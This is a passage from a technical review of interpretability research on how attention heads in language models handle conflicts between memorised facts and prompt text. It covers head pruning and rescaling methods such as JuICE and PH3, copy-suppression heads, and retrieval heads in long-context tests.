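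The two forms of prompt differ in several ways besides length. One substitution prompt states once that LeBron James plays tennis, which is false, and then repeats the sentence but stops before the answer. The coherent version uses the word "tennis" four times, praises James's skill at it, and ends with an explicit question and the start of an answer. Any of these differences could have reversed a head's effect, and the experiment does not separate them. Even the coherent version is only a paragraph long, and every sentence in it supports the false claim, with no irrelevant documents and no passage that gives the true answer.

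This test also differs in method from the work it challenges. Jin and colleagues used path patching, so their scores exclude any effect that passes through later heads, whereas Li and colleagues let the rest of the network respond to the removal. Head 9.3 might write much the same thing in both cases while later heads use it differently. The table shows that the effect of removing a head can reverse, which matters to someone who wants to prune it, but it does not show that the head's own output has switched which answer it supports.

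### Why useful prunings can cancel out

Li and colleagues next tested removing several heads at once. They used a small share of the capital prompts to find the heads whose individual removal most raised the probability of the true capital in coherent conflicts. They then removed the best of these heads together and measured the result on the remaining prompts.

| Heads removed | Probability of the true capital |
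|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Best 1 | 0.12 |
| Best 3 | 0.24 |
| Best 10 | 0.14 |

Removing three heads improved results more than removing one, but removing another seven erased almost half of the gain from the first three. Each of the ten removals had seemed to help when tested alone.

In those tests, every other head was working normally. Once three heads are missing, the residual stream that reaches later layers no longer contains their output. A head in a later layer may therefore attend to different words and write something different itself. Its score from the intact model is then weak evidence of what removing it will do.

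*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), which studies how text in a prompt distracts models, makes a similar objection to scoring heads individually. Its optimisation method searches for a whole set of heads at once, and gave better results on its task than the method of Jin and colleagues. Heads do not always interfere with each other, however. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) studies heads that help a model work out a task from examples, and separates heads that support the answer from heads that oppose it. Across six settings, the effect of removing both groups together was close to the sum of the effects of removing each group alone.

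### A model with two heads

To show how removing one head can change another, Li and colleagues constructed a transformer small enough to analyse by hand. It has two layers, each with a single attention head, and no feed-forward blocks. It has to perform two tasks:

- In factual recall, the sequence contains a subject token among filler tokens and ends with a query token. The model should give the answer that it has stored for that subject.
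- In induction, the query token appears once in the middle of the sequence and again at the end. The model should repeat whatever came after it the first time.

Suppose the query token is "is" and one subject token stands for "the capital of France", whose stored answer is "Paris". A knowledge conflict arises when the sequence contains this subject and, elsewhere, "is Rome". When the sequence ends in "is", recall would produce "Paris" and induction would produce "Rome".

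The first head copies information about each token into the vector at the next position. The vector for "Rome" therefore carries a mark showing that "is" came just before it. At the end of the sequence, the second head gives an attention score of $C_1$ to any position with this mark and a score of $C_2$ to the subject. From a marked filler word it writes the same word, with strength $C_3$. From the subject it writes the stored answer, with strength $C_4$. In a sequence of $T$ tokens, the two answers receive approximately these logits:

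$$\text{logit}(\text{Rome}) = \frac{C_3\, e^{C_1}}{Z}, \qquad \text{logit}(\text{Paris}) = \frac{C_4\, e^{C_2}}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{C_1} + e^{C_2} + T - 2$$

The model therefore gives the memorised answer when

$$C_3\, e^{C_1} < C_4\, e^{C_2}$$

and otherwise gives the answer in the prompt. The second head raises both logits at once, so neither "memory head" nor "context head" describes it fully. Li and colleagues add that the constants depend partly on how often training included each task. They connect this with the finding of Yu and colleagues that models hold on to common facts more firmly.

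For example, let $T = 8$, $C_1 = 4$, $C_2 = 2$ and $C_3 = C_4 = 1$. "Rome" then gets a logit of 0.80 and "Paris" 0.11, so the model follows the prompt. If we remove the first head, the vector for "Rome" loses its mark and its attention score falls from 4 to 0. The second head then draws mostly on the subject, which gives "Paris" a logit of 0.51 and "Rome" 0.07. The second head has changed from a context head into a memory head, although its weights are the same.

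In the intact model, both heads help produce "Rome", and Li and colleagues point out that a search for influential context heads could select both. Pruning both would be a mistake, because nothing would then supply "Paris" and the model could only guess. Pruning the first would be enough.

The model proves that shared heads are possible, but it does not show how common they are. Induction needs both of the model's heads, so factual recall must share one of them. A real transformer has hundreds of heads and could use separate ones for the two jobs. Li and colleagues also prove that ordinary training can produce the shared head, but their proof assumes that the first layer has already learned its job perfectly, uses a simplified form of attention and treats all token vectors as orthogonal.

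The theory also explains little about long prompts. The length $T$ appears only in $Z$, which divides both logits, so extra filler would weaken both answers equally and leave the model's choice unchanged. But in real models, filler can change the answer.

### Just Run Twice

Li and colleagues designed an intervention to avoid both problems, the heads that reverse and the prunings that cancel. They call it JuICE, from "Just Run Twice". To make a model rely on its memory, it works as follows:

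1. Take four facts about capitals, and write each one as a clean prompt, a substitution conflict and a coherent conflict.
2. Change one head at a time, amplifying it in some trials and weakening or reversing it in others. Record how the probability of the true capital changes.
3. Make one list of heads to amplify and another of heads to weaken. Leave out any head whose change lowers the total probability of the true capital in any of the three forms of prompt.
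4. Keep the heads with the largest total gains on each list, five for small models and ten for larger ones.
5. When a new prompt arrives, run the model normally and save the outputs of the selected heads.
6. Run the same prompt again. Each time the model reaches a selected head, add a multiple of the saved output to the new one.

In the last step, the new output of a selected head is

$$h^{(2)} + \beta\, h^{(1)}$$

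where $h^{(1)}$ is the output saved from the normal run and $h^{(2)}$ is what the head produces in the second run, after any changes to earlier heads. The researchers choose one positive $\beta$ for the heads to amplify and one negative $\beta$ for the heads to weaken, using a separate set of validation prompts.

In the two-head model, setting $\beta = -1$ for both heads gives the right result where pruning both fails. The first head receives the same input in both runs, so subtracting its saved output removes its contribution completely. The second head now produces 0.51 for "Paris" and 0.07 for "Rome". Its saved output from the normal run was 0.11 for "Paris" and 0.80 for "Rome". Subtracting these values leaves 0.40 for "Paris" and −0.73 for "Rome", which keeps most of the new support for "Paris".

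Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on combined removals in Gemma, and running the model twice helped there too. Changing many heads in a single run was unstable, while the two-run version kept its gains. This makes it less likely that the lower-ranked heads had looked useful only by chance in a small sample, because saving their outputs first should not have helped if they were useless.

The team also tested the selected heads without the first run. This version, JuNE ("Just Run Once"), raised Gemma's average accuracy in coherent conflicts from 0.2% to 52.7%, while the full method raised it to 73.4%. Much of the benefit therefore came from selecting and rescaling the heads. In Olmo-7b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the second run added only about three percentage points.

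The selection step also shows that a head's role doesn't always change with the prompt. JuICE works only if some heads have the same effect on clean prompts, single sentences and paragraphs, and the procedure found such heads in all six models tested. But the selection set already contains paragraphs, so JuICE's success with coherent conflicts does not show that heads chosen on short prompts alone would work on longer ones.

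### JuICE and PH3 compared

Li and colleagues compared JuICE with PH3, the pruning method of Jin and colleagues, on six models. Both methods selected heads using facts about capitals; PH3 used 200 examples and JuICE used four. The first four columns show how often the models gave the memorised answer, as a percentage averaged over the six relations in ParaConflict. Without intervention, these averages were between 11% and 32% in substitution conflicts and at most 2% in coherent ones. The last three columns show results for the opposite goal, making the model follow a passage in NQ-Swap.

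| Model | Substitution, PH3 | Substitution, JuICE | Coherent, PH3 | Coherent, JuICE | NQ-Swap, no change | NQ-Swap, PH3 | NQ-Swap, JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 41.1 | 75.3 | 42.4 | 73.4 | 38.7 | 51.0 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 82.0 | 82.5 | 54.5 | 83.0 | 24.5 | 48.2 | 49.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 78.1 | 84.2 | 39.2 | 84.7 | 18.5 | 25.3 | 35.3 |
| Olmo-7b | 78.4 | 77.5 | 62.3 | 66.5 | 17.1 | 29.4 | 27.4 |
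| Phi2-2.7b | 34.3 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 24.8 | 24.6 | 30.1 |
| StableLM2-1.6b | 64.5 | 71.8 | 43.2 | 63.5 | 10.4 | 11.5 | 13.0 |

JuICE's advantage over PH3 is clearest in coherent conflicts, where it leads by at least 20 points in five of the six models. In Gemma, PH3 also lowered accuracy on clean prompts from 78.1% to 61.2%, while JuICE left it about the same. In substitution conflicts, PH3 did almost as well as JuICE in LLaMA2-7B and slightly better in Olmo-7b. The two methods are not fully comparable, because JuICE can amplify, weaken or reverse heads, while PH3 can only remove them. When PH3 had only four examples, its averages in coherent conflicts rose slightly in LLaMA3-8B, stayed at zero in Phi2-2.7b and fell in the other models.

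The next table gives PH3's results for the two LLaMA models by relation. It shows a pattern hidden by the averages that is directly relevant to whether heads transfer from one kind of prompt to another.

| Relation | LLaMA2-7B, one sentence | LLaMA2-7B, paragraph | LLaMA3-8B, one sentence | LLaMA3-8B, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 95.7 | 90.2 | 94.1 | 92.4 |
| Official language | 90.7 | 84.0 | 96.3 | 84.0 |
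| Book's author | 92.0 | 70.9 | 87.4 | 4.9 |
| Athlete's sport | 87.4 | 37.5 | 86.5 | 14.1 |
| Company's founder | 52.2 | 32.6 | 48.9 | 30.6 |
| Company's headquarters | 74.0 | 12.1 | 55.3 | 9.4 |

Pruning heads chosen using capitals worked well for paragraphs about capitals and also worked for single sentences about most other relations. It often failed when both the relation and the form of the text changed. It still worked for official languages but not for headquarters, even though the answers for headquarters are also cities. The scores for founders look low partly because the models name fewer founders correctly even on clean prompts (57.5% and 61.1%).

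On paragraphs about capitals, PH3 restored at least 87% of the memorised answers in five of the six models, including Gemma, and failed completely only in Phi2-2.7b. This suggests that reversals like those of the four heads are not always enough to defeat pruning. A pruned set may contain enough stable heads to outweigh those that reverse. Li and colleagues do not specify whether PH3's 200 selection examples included paragraphs. If they were all single sentences, as in the original method, PH3 transferred successfully from sentences to paragraphs on this one relation. Jin and colleagues tested rewritten documents only on capitals, so they could not have found the failures on other relations.

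For NQ-Swap, JuICE and PH3 both selected their heads on a very different task, completing a proverb with an unexpected word. One prompt asks for a quotation ending in "early" and supplies its opening words, "Better late than". Heads selected on these short prompts still helped with passages from Wikipedia. JuICE added 2.6 to 25.0 percentage points. PH3 came within about two points of JuICE in LLaMA2-7B and StableLM2-1.6b and beat it in Olmo-7b.

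A third method, context-aware decoding, did better than both at making the answer follow the passage in half of the models, without changing any heads. Li and colleagues included it for comparison. It exaggerates the difference between the model's output probabilities with and without the passage. On NQ-Swap it scored 41.0% in Olmo-7b, 41.1% in Phi2-2.7b and 37.0% in StableLM2-1.6b, where JuICE scored 27.4%, 30.1% and 13.0%.

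### Tests by other teams

JuICE has also outperformed PH3 on newer models. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, compared the two methods on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. They used two sets of factual conflicts, NQ-Swap and MacNoise, and steered each model both towards memory and towards the context. JuICE scored higher in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception was Qwen3 on NQ-Swap, where PH3 raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 36.7% to 51.5% and JuICE raised it to 48.4%. (The results table credits each method to the other's paper, presumably by mistake.) But on two harder benchmarks with retrieved documents, JuICE improved on the unmodified model in only one of eight cases.

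Better steering is only indirect evidence about what the heads do. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) tested more directly whether one head can support two rival answers, although they studied conflicts within a model's memory. They further trained four models on biographies of invented people, some of whom had two biographies that disagreed on details such as which university they had attended. For each conflict, they found the 30 heads that contributed most to each answer, then discarded those that contributed strongly to both. On average, 7 to 14 heads remained. For real facts that change over time or are open to dispute, 5 to 11 remained.

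Most of the influential heads supported both answers, and this was more common with real facts than with invented ones. Discarding these shared heads made JuICE more effective in nearly every case. With real facts, it switched OPT-2.7B from one answer to the other 87% of the time, up from 68%. Pham and colleagues used only the two-run part of JuICE and chose heads by their contribution to the answer, so their results do not test JuICE's method of selecting heads that work across several forms of prompt.

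Pham and colleagues also looked for heads that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the conflicts. Replacing the outputs of those heads with outputs from a model trained without the contradictions changed at most 29% of answers about real facts. They take this as evidence against an easily found circuit that handles every conflict, but note that their search was coarse and that path patching might find shared heads it missed.

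Work on other tasks suggests that some heads keep their roles better than others. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, head 11.4 works against the correct answer when a model has to infer a rule from examples, but removing it makes the correct answer less likely when the task is to give a word's opposite. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* reports that, of the 20 late-layer heads in Qwen3-4B most affected by misleading examples, 10 were the same on two different tasks. Of the 20 heads whose attention was most sensitive to those examples, only 4 were the same. When the examples were misleading, removing ten late-layer heads found on one task improved performance on the other by an average of 3.8% across models.

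None of these experiments repeats the test of individual heads on both a sentence and a paragraph. Fouilhé and colleagues cite the reversal, but they did not intervene on any heads. In their study, supportive paragraphs raised the probability of the false answer by a median of 0.19 compared with single sentences, with a range of 0.01 to 0.57 across models. This confirms that the form of the text matters in many models besides Gemma, but heads with fixed roles could produce the same shift if the paragraph made the context heads respond more strongly.

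## The view that these heads copy or suppress copying whatever the facts are

In both accounts so far, a memory head helps a model answer "Paris" because it carries something the model remembers about France. A third account needs no such memory, only a head that lowers the probability of any word the model is about to repeat from the prompt. After "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", that head would make "Rome" less likely, and the model would answer "Paris" if that was the next most likely word. Head attribution would show the head favouring the remembered answer, and pruning it would make the model follow the prompt more often, just as if the head recalled facts. The two explanations predict different results when the word in the prompt is true.

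### Induction heads and copy suppression

An induction head is the simplest kind of copying head. When a token *a* appears again in a text, the head attends to the token *b* that followed it earlier and raises the probability that *b* comes next. In the France prompt, "Rome" came after the first "is", so an induction head raises the probability of "Rome" after the second. The standard way to find these heads is to show a model a sequence of random tokens twice. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports 13 to 15 of them in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, using sequences of 128 tokens. Random tokens contain no facts, so a head that passes this test copies whether or not the text is true.

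Other heads do the opposite. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They describe its work in three steps, with the prompt "All's fair in love and" as an example:

1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word already in the prompt.
2. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" because the model is currently predicting it.
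3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The team first checked this description against the head's weights. They calculated what the head would write if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores the head would lower most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". The team also calculated which token would attract the head's attention when the model was predicting a given word. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it was that same word.

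They then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect survived:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{suppression only}}}{\bar D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

Each $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence of the model's output probabilities from those in the normal run. The result was 76.9% on ordinary web text. This evidence is unusually broad, since most claims about heads rest on a single template, but it concerns one head in a small model from 2019 that reads at most 1,024 tokens. Of all the heads compared, head 10.7 also suppressed repeats the most in random sequences, where it could not have been reacting to a false statement.

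McDougall and colleagues found that the head often makes related forms of a word less likely too, such as "prison" after "prisons". They found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models but did not work out its mechanism there.

The second step matters for pruning because the head has nothing to suppress if earlier layers do not predict "Rome". When the team disabled the heads that copy names in GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppressed those names less, which accounted for 39% of the model's compensation for the loss. Pruning a context head may therefore also reduce suppression by other heads, which would hide part of the context head's effect.

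Suppression may develop as a correction to indiscriminate copying. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed three small Pythia models through training on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should end in "Mary". Early in training, the smallest model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one only 32% of the time, partly because some heads were already copying the repeated name. At that point, the head that later suppressed the repeated name put less than 1% of its attention on the name's second mention, compared with 93% by the end of training. Transplanting the fully trained head's weights into the early models closed 35% to 68% of the gap to their final performance.

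### The "Redefine" prompts

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) connected these heads with knowledge conflicts. It used CounterFact to build 10,000 prompts each for GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of cases. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 supplied about 70% of the total push in favor of the true answer over the false one, so they are memory heads by the usual definition.

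Both heads, however, attended mainly to the false answer, "Google". Each lowered the logit of "Google" by about 1.1, more than any other head, and gave the true answer, "Apple", less support than the average head in its layer. When Ortu and colleagues disabled both heads, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

They also tried strengthening the heads, but only at a single point. If $A_{ij}$ is the attention from the last position $i$ to the false answer at position $j$, they set

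$$A_{ij} \leftarrow \alpha\, A_{ij}$$

after the softmax, which leaves the head's other attention weights unchanged. With $\alpha = 5$, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50% in GPT-2 small. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%.

A made-up example shows how this could work without any recall. Suppose "Google" has a logit of 15 and "Apple" 13, after one head has subtracted 1.1 from "Google". If the head's attention is multiplied by five, the head subtracts 5.5 instead, and "Google" falls to 10.6. "Apple" becomes the answer, though its logit has not changed. If an irrelevant word had been in second place, it would have become the answer instead.

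Ortu and colleagues concluded that the true answer prevails mainly because these heads penalise the false one. They still described the change as strengthening factual recall. Their prompts always contained a falsehood, so they could not show whether the heads respond to falsehood or to repetition.

### Changing the wording

Campregher and colleagues reran these experiments and tried to separate the two possibilities. They got similar results, except that $\alpha = 10$ did slightly better than 5 in GPT-2 small. Boosting random heads in the same layers mostly left the false answers in place, so the choice of heads mattered.

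They replaced "Redefine" with nine other openings, including "Repeat", "This is true" and "Pretend the following is true". The important heads in GPT-2 small favoured the same answer each time, with limited changes in strength. They then varied the sentences themselves. The "Consider" form reads "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google", and the "People know" form begins "Many people know iPhone." The table shows the percentage of true answers from GPT-2 small.

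| False statement | Sentence to complete | No change | α = 5 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 4.1 | 50.3 | 52.7 |
| Plain | Consider | 6.0 | 61.8 | 39.2 |
| Plain | People know | 7.5 | 60.7 | 34.7 |
| Consider | Plain | 21.9 | 76.5 | 54.3 |
| Consider | Consider | 0.5 | 29.0 | 44.8 |
| Consider | People know | 2.6 | 56.4 | 47.9 |
| People know | Plain | 19.3 | 69.9 | 38.2 |
| People know | Consider | 7.6 | 61.3 | 32.6 |
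| People know | People know | 0.1 | 29.9 | 33.0 |

Boosting the heads helped with every combination of sentence forms. For each form of the second sentence, the model gave the fewest true answers when the first sentence had the same form, and it needed a stronger boost to reach its best result. This pattern is expected if the heads counteract induction, which relies on matching text. A retrieved passage rarely matches the question word for word, so a boost chosen on repeated sentences may be too strong for it.

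A second reproduction, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), followed the false statement with an ordinary question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" GPT-2 small gave the true answer in 49.8% of cases, compared with 5.0% when the prompt repeated the sentence, though the two sets of facts were partly different. Changing the format had about as much effect as boosting the heads.

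Boosting the heads on these questions gave the following results.

| GPT-2 small, 4,329 questions | True answer | False answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads unchanged | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Heads boosted, α = 5 | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

The boost eliminated nearly 2,000 false answers but added only about 600 true ones. In the other cases, the model gave neither answer. If the head recalled facts, such as who developed the iPhone, the boost should have added more true answers.

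### Answers visible in the question

Many of the "Redefine" prompts also contain the true answer, because product names such as "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007" include the maker's name. Campregher and colleagues found the true answer inside the subject in 62% of GPT-2 small's prompts and 29% of Pythia-6.9B's. With $\alpha = 10$, GPT-2 small gave the true answer in 71% of the prompts whose subject contained it and in 23% of the other prompts. In 45% of those other prompts, it gave neither the true nor the false answer.

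The boost acts only on attention to the false answer, so the model can still copy "Honda" from the subject. Much of the apparent improvement in factual recall could be this kind of copying. The difference between the two groups was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, where boosting raised the share of true answers on prompts without a hint from about 30% to about 40%.

A fault in the data probably exaggerates the gap in GPT-2 small. Ortu and colleagues meant to keep only facts that the model had learned. But Dotsinski and colleagues found that, when no false statement came first, the true answer was GPT-2 small's top prediction for just 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, compared with 9,137 for Pythia-6.9B. Campregher and colleagues used the same data, so some of GPT-2 small's failures may be cases in which it hadn't learned the fact.

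### When the prompt states the truth

In their most direct test, Campregher and colleagues replaced the false answer in each prompt with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Boosting the heads on these prompts should reduce the number of correct answers if the heads suppress copying in general, but should have little effect if they suppress only what the model treats as false.

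Accuracy fell steadily as the boost increased. GPT-2 small was correct less than 90% of the time with $\alpha = 5$ and less than 70% with $\alpha = 10$. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% with $\alpha = 10$, and most of its wrong answers were "the" or "also". Campregher and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress copying in general.

The Pythia-6.9B result is stronger evidence than the GPT-2 small result because the fault in the data affects it less. GPT-2 small had learned only slightly more than half of the facts, so a head that suppressed only statements conflicting with what the model had learned might still suppress some true ones. This cannot explain a loss of more than 30% in Pythia-6.9B, which had learned about 91% of the facts.

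The test still doesn't show that the heads affect true and false words equally. A true answer has support from both the prompt and memory, so its logit can fall further before another word's logit exceeds it. Comparing how far the heads lower the logits of true and false words would be a better test than counting answers.

*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) supports this general view. It studies questions with several correct answers and finds that attention to the answers already given lowers their probability. The suppressed answers are true, and suppressing them helps the model avoid repeating itself.

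Suppression of copying also happens outside attention heads, though the reported effects are small. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) disabled 12 neurons in the last feed-forward block of Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on short prompts that contradicted its memory. Of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's memory, 2.5% switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.3% when they disabled random neurons. Of the answers that had come from memory, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random neurons.

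This evidence does not show that every memory head suppresses copying. In the transplant experiment by Kahardipraja and colleagues, heads carried details about one person into answers about another, which suppression alone could not do.

### The category of the answer

A head that suppressed all copying equally should behave the same way whatever the question is about. To test this, Campregher and colleagues grouped the prompts by type of subject and type of answer, then repeated head attribution on each group. In GPT-2 small, the type of answer mattered far more than the type of subject. The main heads varied in strength across groups, but each kept favouring the same side.

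Pythia-6.9B showed sharper differences:

- Head 16.17 supported the false answer only when the answers were organisations, and head 19.31 only when they were not.
- Head 20.18, one of the three that Ortu's team had boosted, favoured the true answer for places and languages but had little influence for organisations. Its weights promote words related to places and languages.
- Head 24.5 supported the false answer when the answers were places and the true one when they were languages.
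- Head 18.10 also changed sides between categories.

The last two heads are easy to miss in an ordinary search because their average contributions to the difference between the two answers, over the whole dataset, were 0.03 and 0.00. But head 24.5's contribution had a standard deviation of 0.78, so on individual prompts it often shifted the difference strongly toward one answer or the other.

These figures come from head attribution, and the team did not boost or remove heads separately for each category. They still suggest that "suppresses copying" is too simple a description of the larger model. The geographical head that Yu and colleagues found is similar evidence. A head may copy or suppress only certain kinds of words, in which case its apparent role depends on the kinds of answers in the test data.

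Dotsinski and colleagues also sorted GPT-2 small's prompts by topic and found that boosting made true answers outnumber false ones only for vehicles, for computers and electronics, and for internet and telecoms. The first two topics made up more than half of the dataset and were mostly questions about products named after their makers. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found no small group of heads that controlled the outcome. Disabling the one head that strongly favoured the false answer, or boosting the two that most favoured the true one, raised true answers only from 15% to about 22%.

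### What this predicts for retrieved passages

In the example of the French president's residence, one retrieved passage wrongly names the Luxembourg Palace and another correctly names the Élysée. Boosting a head that recalls facts should make the model more likely to answer "Élysée". Boosting a head that suppresses copying should lower the probability of whichever name the model is about to repeat, including "Élysée" from the correct passage. A developer who boosted copy-suppressing heads to protect a model from forged documents would also make it worse at using accurate ones. Removing those heads would make both names easier to copy.

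If the answer starts with "The", the effect might not show at the first token, because "the" is one of the words head 10.7 suppresses least.

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies copying heads that make words from the context more probable, whether or not those words are useful. Such heads made up only 2% to 4% of all heads. Disabling a set of them shared across different kinds of facts improved accuracy with distracting context by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points in five of six models.

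Each extra mention of an answer gives copying heads another source, but the stronger prediction should also trigger more suppression, so this view alone doesn't predict which effect will be larger. On short prompts, copying easily outweighs suppression. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated the false capital twice, every Pythia model they tested favoured it in 85% to 97% of cases. The model with 2.8 billion parameters had favoured it in only 29% of cases when it was stated once. Suppression may also have increased, but not enough to change the outcome.

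*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested repetition with real web text and yes-or-no questions. Each model received paragraphs that opposed its initial answer, either from different documents or as paraphrases of a single document. Across four models, paraphrases changed 70–77% of answers, and different documents changed 63–68%. But when a model did change its answer, it needed more paraphrases (about two on average) than different documents (about 1.4).

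Repetition therefore affects answers in realistic contexts, but this result provides little evidence about copying heads. The models answered "Yes" or "No", which they did not need to copy from the paragraphs, and Naphade did not examine the models' internals.

No published study appears to have tested the central prediction on long text. Such a test would boost or remove known suppressing heads while a model reads several passages that include the correct answer. The five-passage experiment by Jin and colleagues comes closest, because the heads they pruned may have included copy suppressors, but they did not test for suppression.

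A method from research on heads that copy from long contexts could help test this view. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) measures how much each head adds to the logit of the correct answer from the relevant passage and from the rest of the text, and it keeps negative values. A negative score usually means that most of the head's support comes from outside the relevant passage, so it does not by itself identify a head that suppresses copying. To find such a head, researchers would need to check whether the contribution from the relevant passage alone is negative both when the passage is true and when it is false.

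## The view that long contexts depend on heads that locate evidence

A head can copy the false answer "Luxembourg" only if it attends to that word. This is easy in a fifteen-token prompt, where the false answer comes directly before the question. With five retrieved passages, the model has to find the one sentence, from a travel site, that contains the false answer before it can copy or suppress it. If the model misses that sentence, it will probably answer "the Élysée Palace" from memory. It would give the same answer if it had found the sentence but relied on its memory instead.

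The answer alone does not distinguish these two cases. As a simplification, suppose that a model can follow a passage only after locating the relevant words:

$$P(\text{follow}) = P(\text{locate}) \times P(\text{prefer the passage} \mid \text{locate})$$

A model might answer from the passage in 80% of short prompts but only 40% of long ones. It may locate the right words in only half of the long prompts, but still answer from them rather than from memory 80% of the time when it does. Or it may locate them every time but answer from them less often. Turning down a memory head might help in the second case but would do little in the first.

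According to this view, answers from long contexts depend mainly on a small set of retrieval heads that locate the evidence. Most of the support for this view comes from tests on text about which the model has no stored knowledge, so they test how heads locate evidence when nothing conflicts with it.

### The needle-in-a-haystack test

Wu, Wang and colleagues introduced the term "retrieval head" in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024). They used a test in which the experimenter hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. One of their needles was a claim that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

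For each model, the team used three needles, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and 10 positions from the start of the text to the end, which makes 600 tests. As the model wrote its answer, they checked every head at every token. A head counted as copying a token if the word it attended to most was inside the needle and was the same word the model was producing. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copied, the head's retrieval score is

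$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's scores over all tests and called any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head.

In models from four families, only 3% to 6% of heads passed this threshold, and 45% to 73% scored zero. In a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to long texts, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test. The others were active only for some words or some texts.

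Retrieval heads resemble the induction heads described earlier, but *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) defines an induction head as one that responds to a repeated token nearby, and a retrieval head as one that copies distant text because it is needed to answer the question. Retrieval heads are therefore the better candidates for RAG, where a passage rarely repeats the wording of the question.

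The score records where a head attends but not what it writes, which is a weakness when studying knowledge conflicts. If a model produced a word despite a copy-suppressing head, such as 10.7 in GPT-2 small, the word would count toward that head's score just as it would for a head that helped produce it.

### What pruning did

When Wu and colleagues pruned the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Pruning random heads had a much smaller effect. A model missing some of its retrieval heads might mention the sandwich but leave out Dolores Park, while a model missing all of them recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead. Wu and colleagues also observed that when a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, an "attention sink" where heads often put attention that isn't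 needed elsewhere.

The team also tested Mistral 7B on questions about recent news articles. Pruning retrieval heads lowered its F1 score, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, by as much as 23.1%. Pruning made little difference on general knowledge and mathematics questions that the model answered directly, but it lowered performance when the model wrote out its reasoning first, presumably because the model had to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

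None of this text contradicted the models' memory. Wu and colleagues checked by hand that the models could not answer the needle questions unaided, and they chose news too recent to be in the model's training data. The Golden Gate Bridge answer is still suggestive, because the model answered with something typical of San Francisco when it lost access to the needle. A model that misses the travel site's sentence would similarly answer with the Élysée.

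Retrieval heads largely persist through further training. Wu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between the retrieval scores of a base model and those of versions adapted for chat or longer texts. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports a similar result. In one type of model, continued training kept all the retrieval heads found after the initial training and raised their average number from four to seven. A list made before such training would therefore still be correct but would miss the new heads.

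### Heads that connect a question with its evidence

Copying is only one way to use a passage. A model may need to paraphrase it or combine it with another, and a head that helps with this may never attend to the exact word being produced. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore measured attention from the question to the relevant documents:

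$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t_q \in q}\; \sum_{t_d \in D^*} A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $D^*$ contains the tokens of the documents that answer it, and $A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$ is head $h$'s attention from a question token to a token in those documents. The method needs someone to mark the relevant documents, but it doesn't need the answer. Zhang and colleagues computed the score on realistic tasks, including 70 questions about long chat histories.

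In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of the 32 highest-scoring query-focused heads were also among the 32 best copying heads. The top 64 of each type had 32 heads in common. Pruning the 32 query-focused heads almost completely destroyed the model's performance on the needle test. Pruning the 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though the team had used needles to find them.

Both the new scoring rule and the choice of text contributed to the improvement. The team used 16 heads to rank chat sessions by relevance and measured recall, the share of the right material that appeared near the top. In Qwen2.5 7B, recall was 70.7% with the copying heads, 79.7% with heads chosen using the new score on the old needle texts, and 83.2% with heads chosen using the new score on chat histories.

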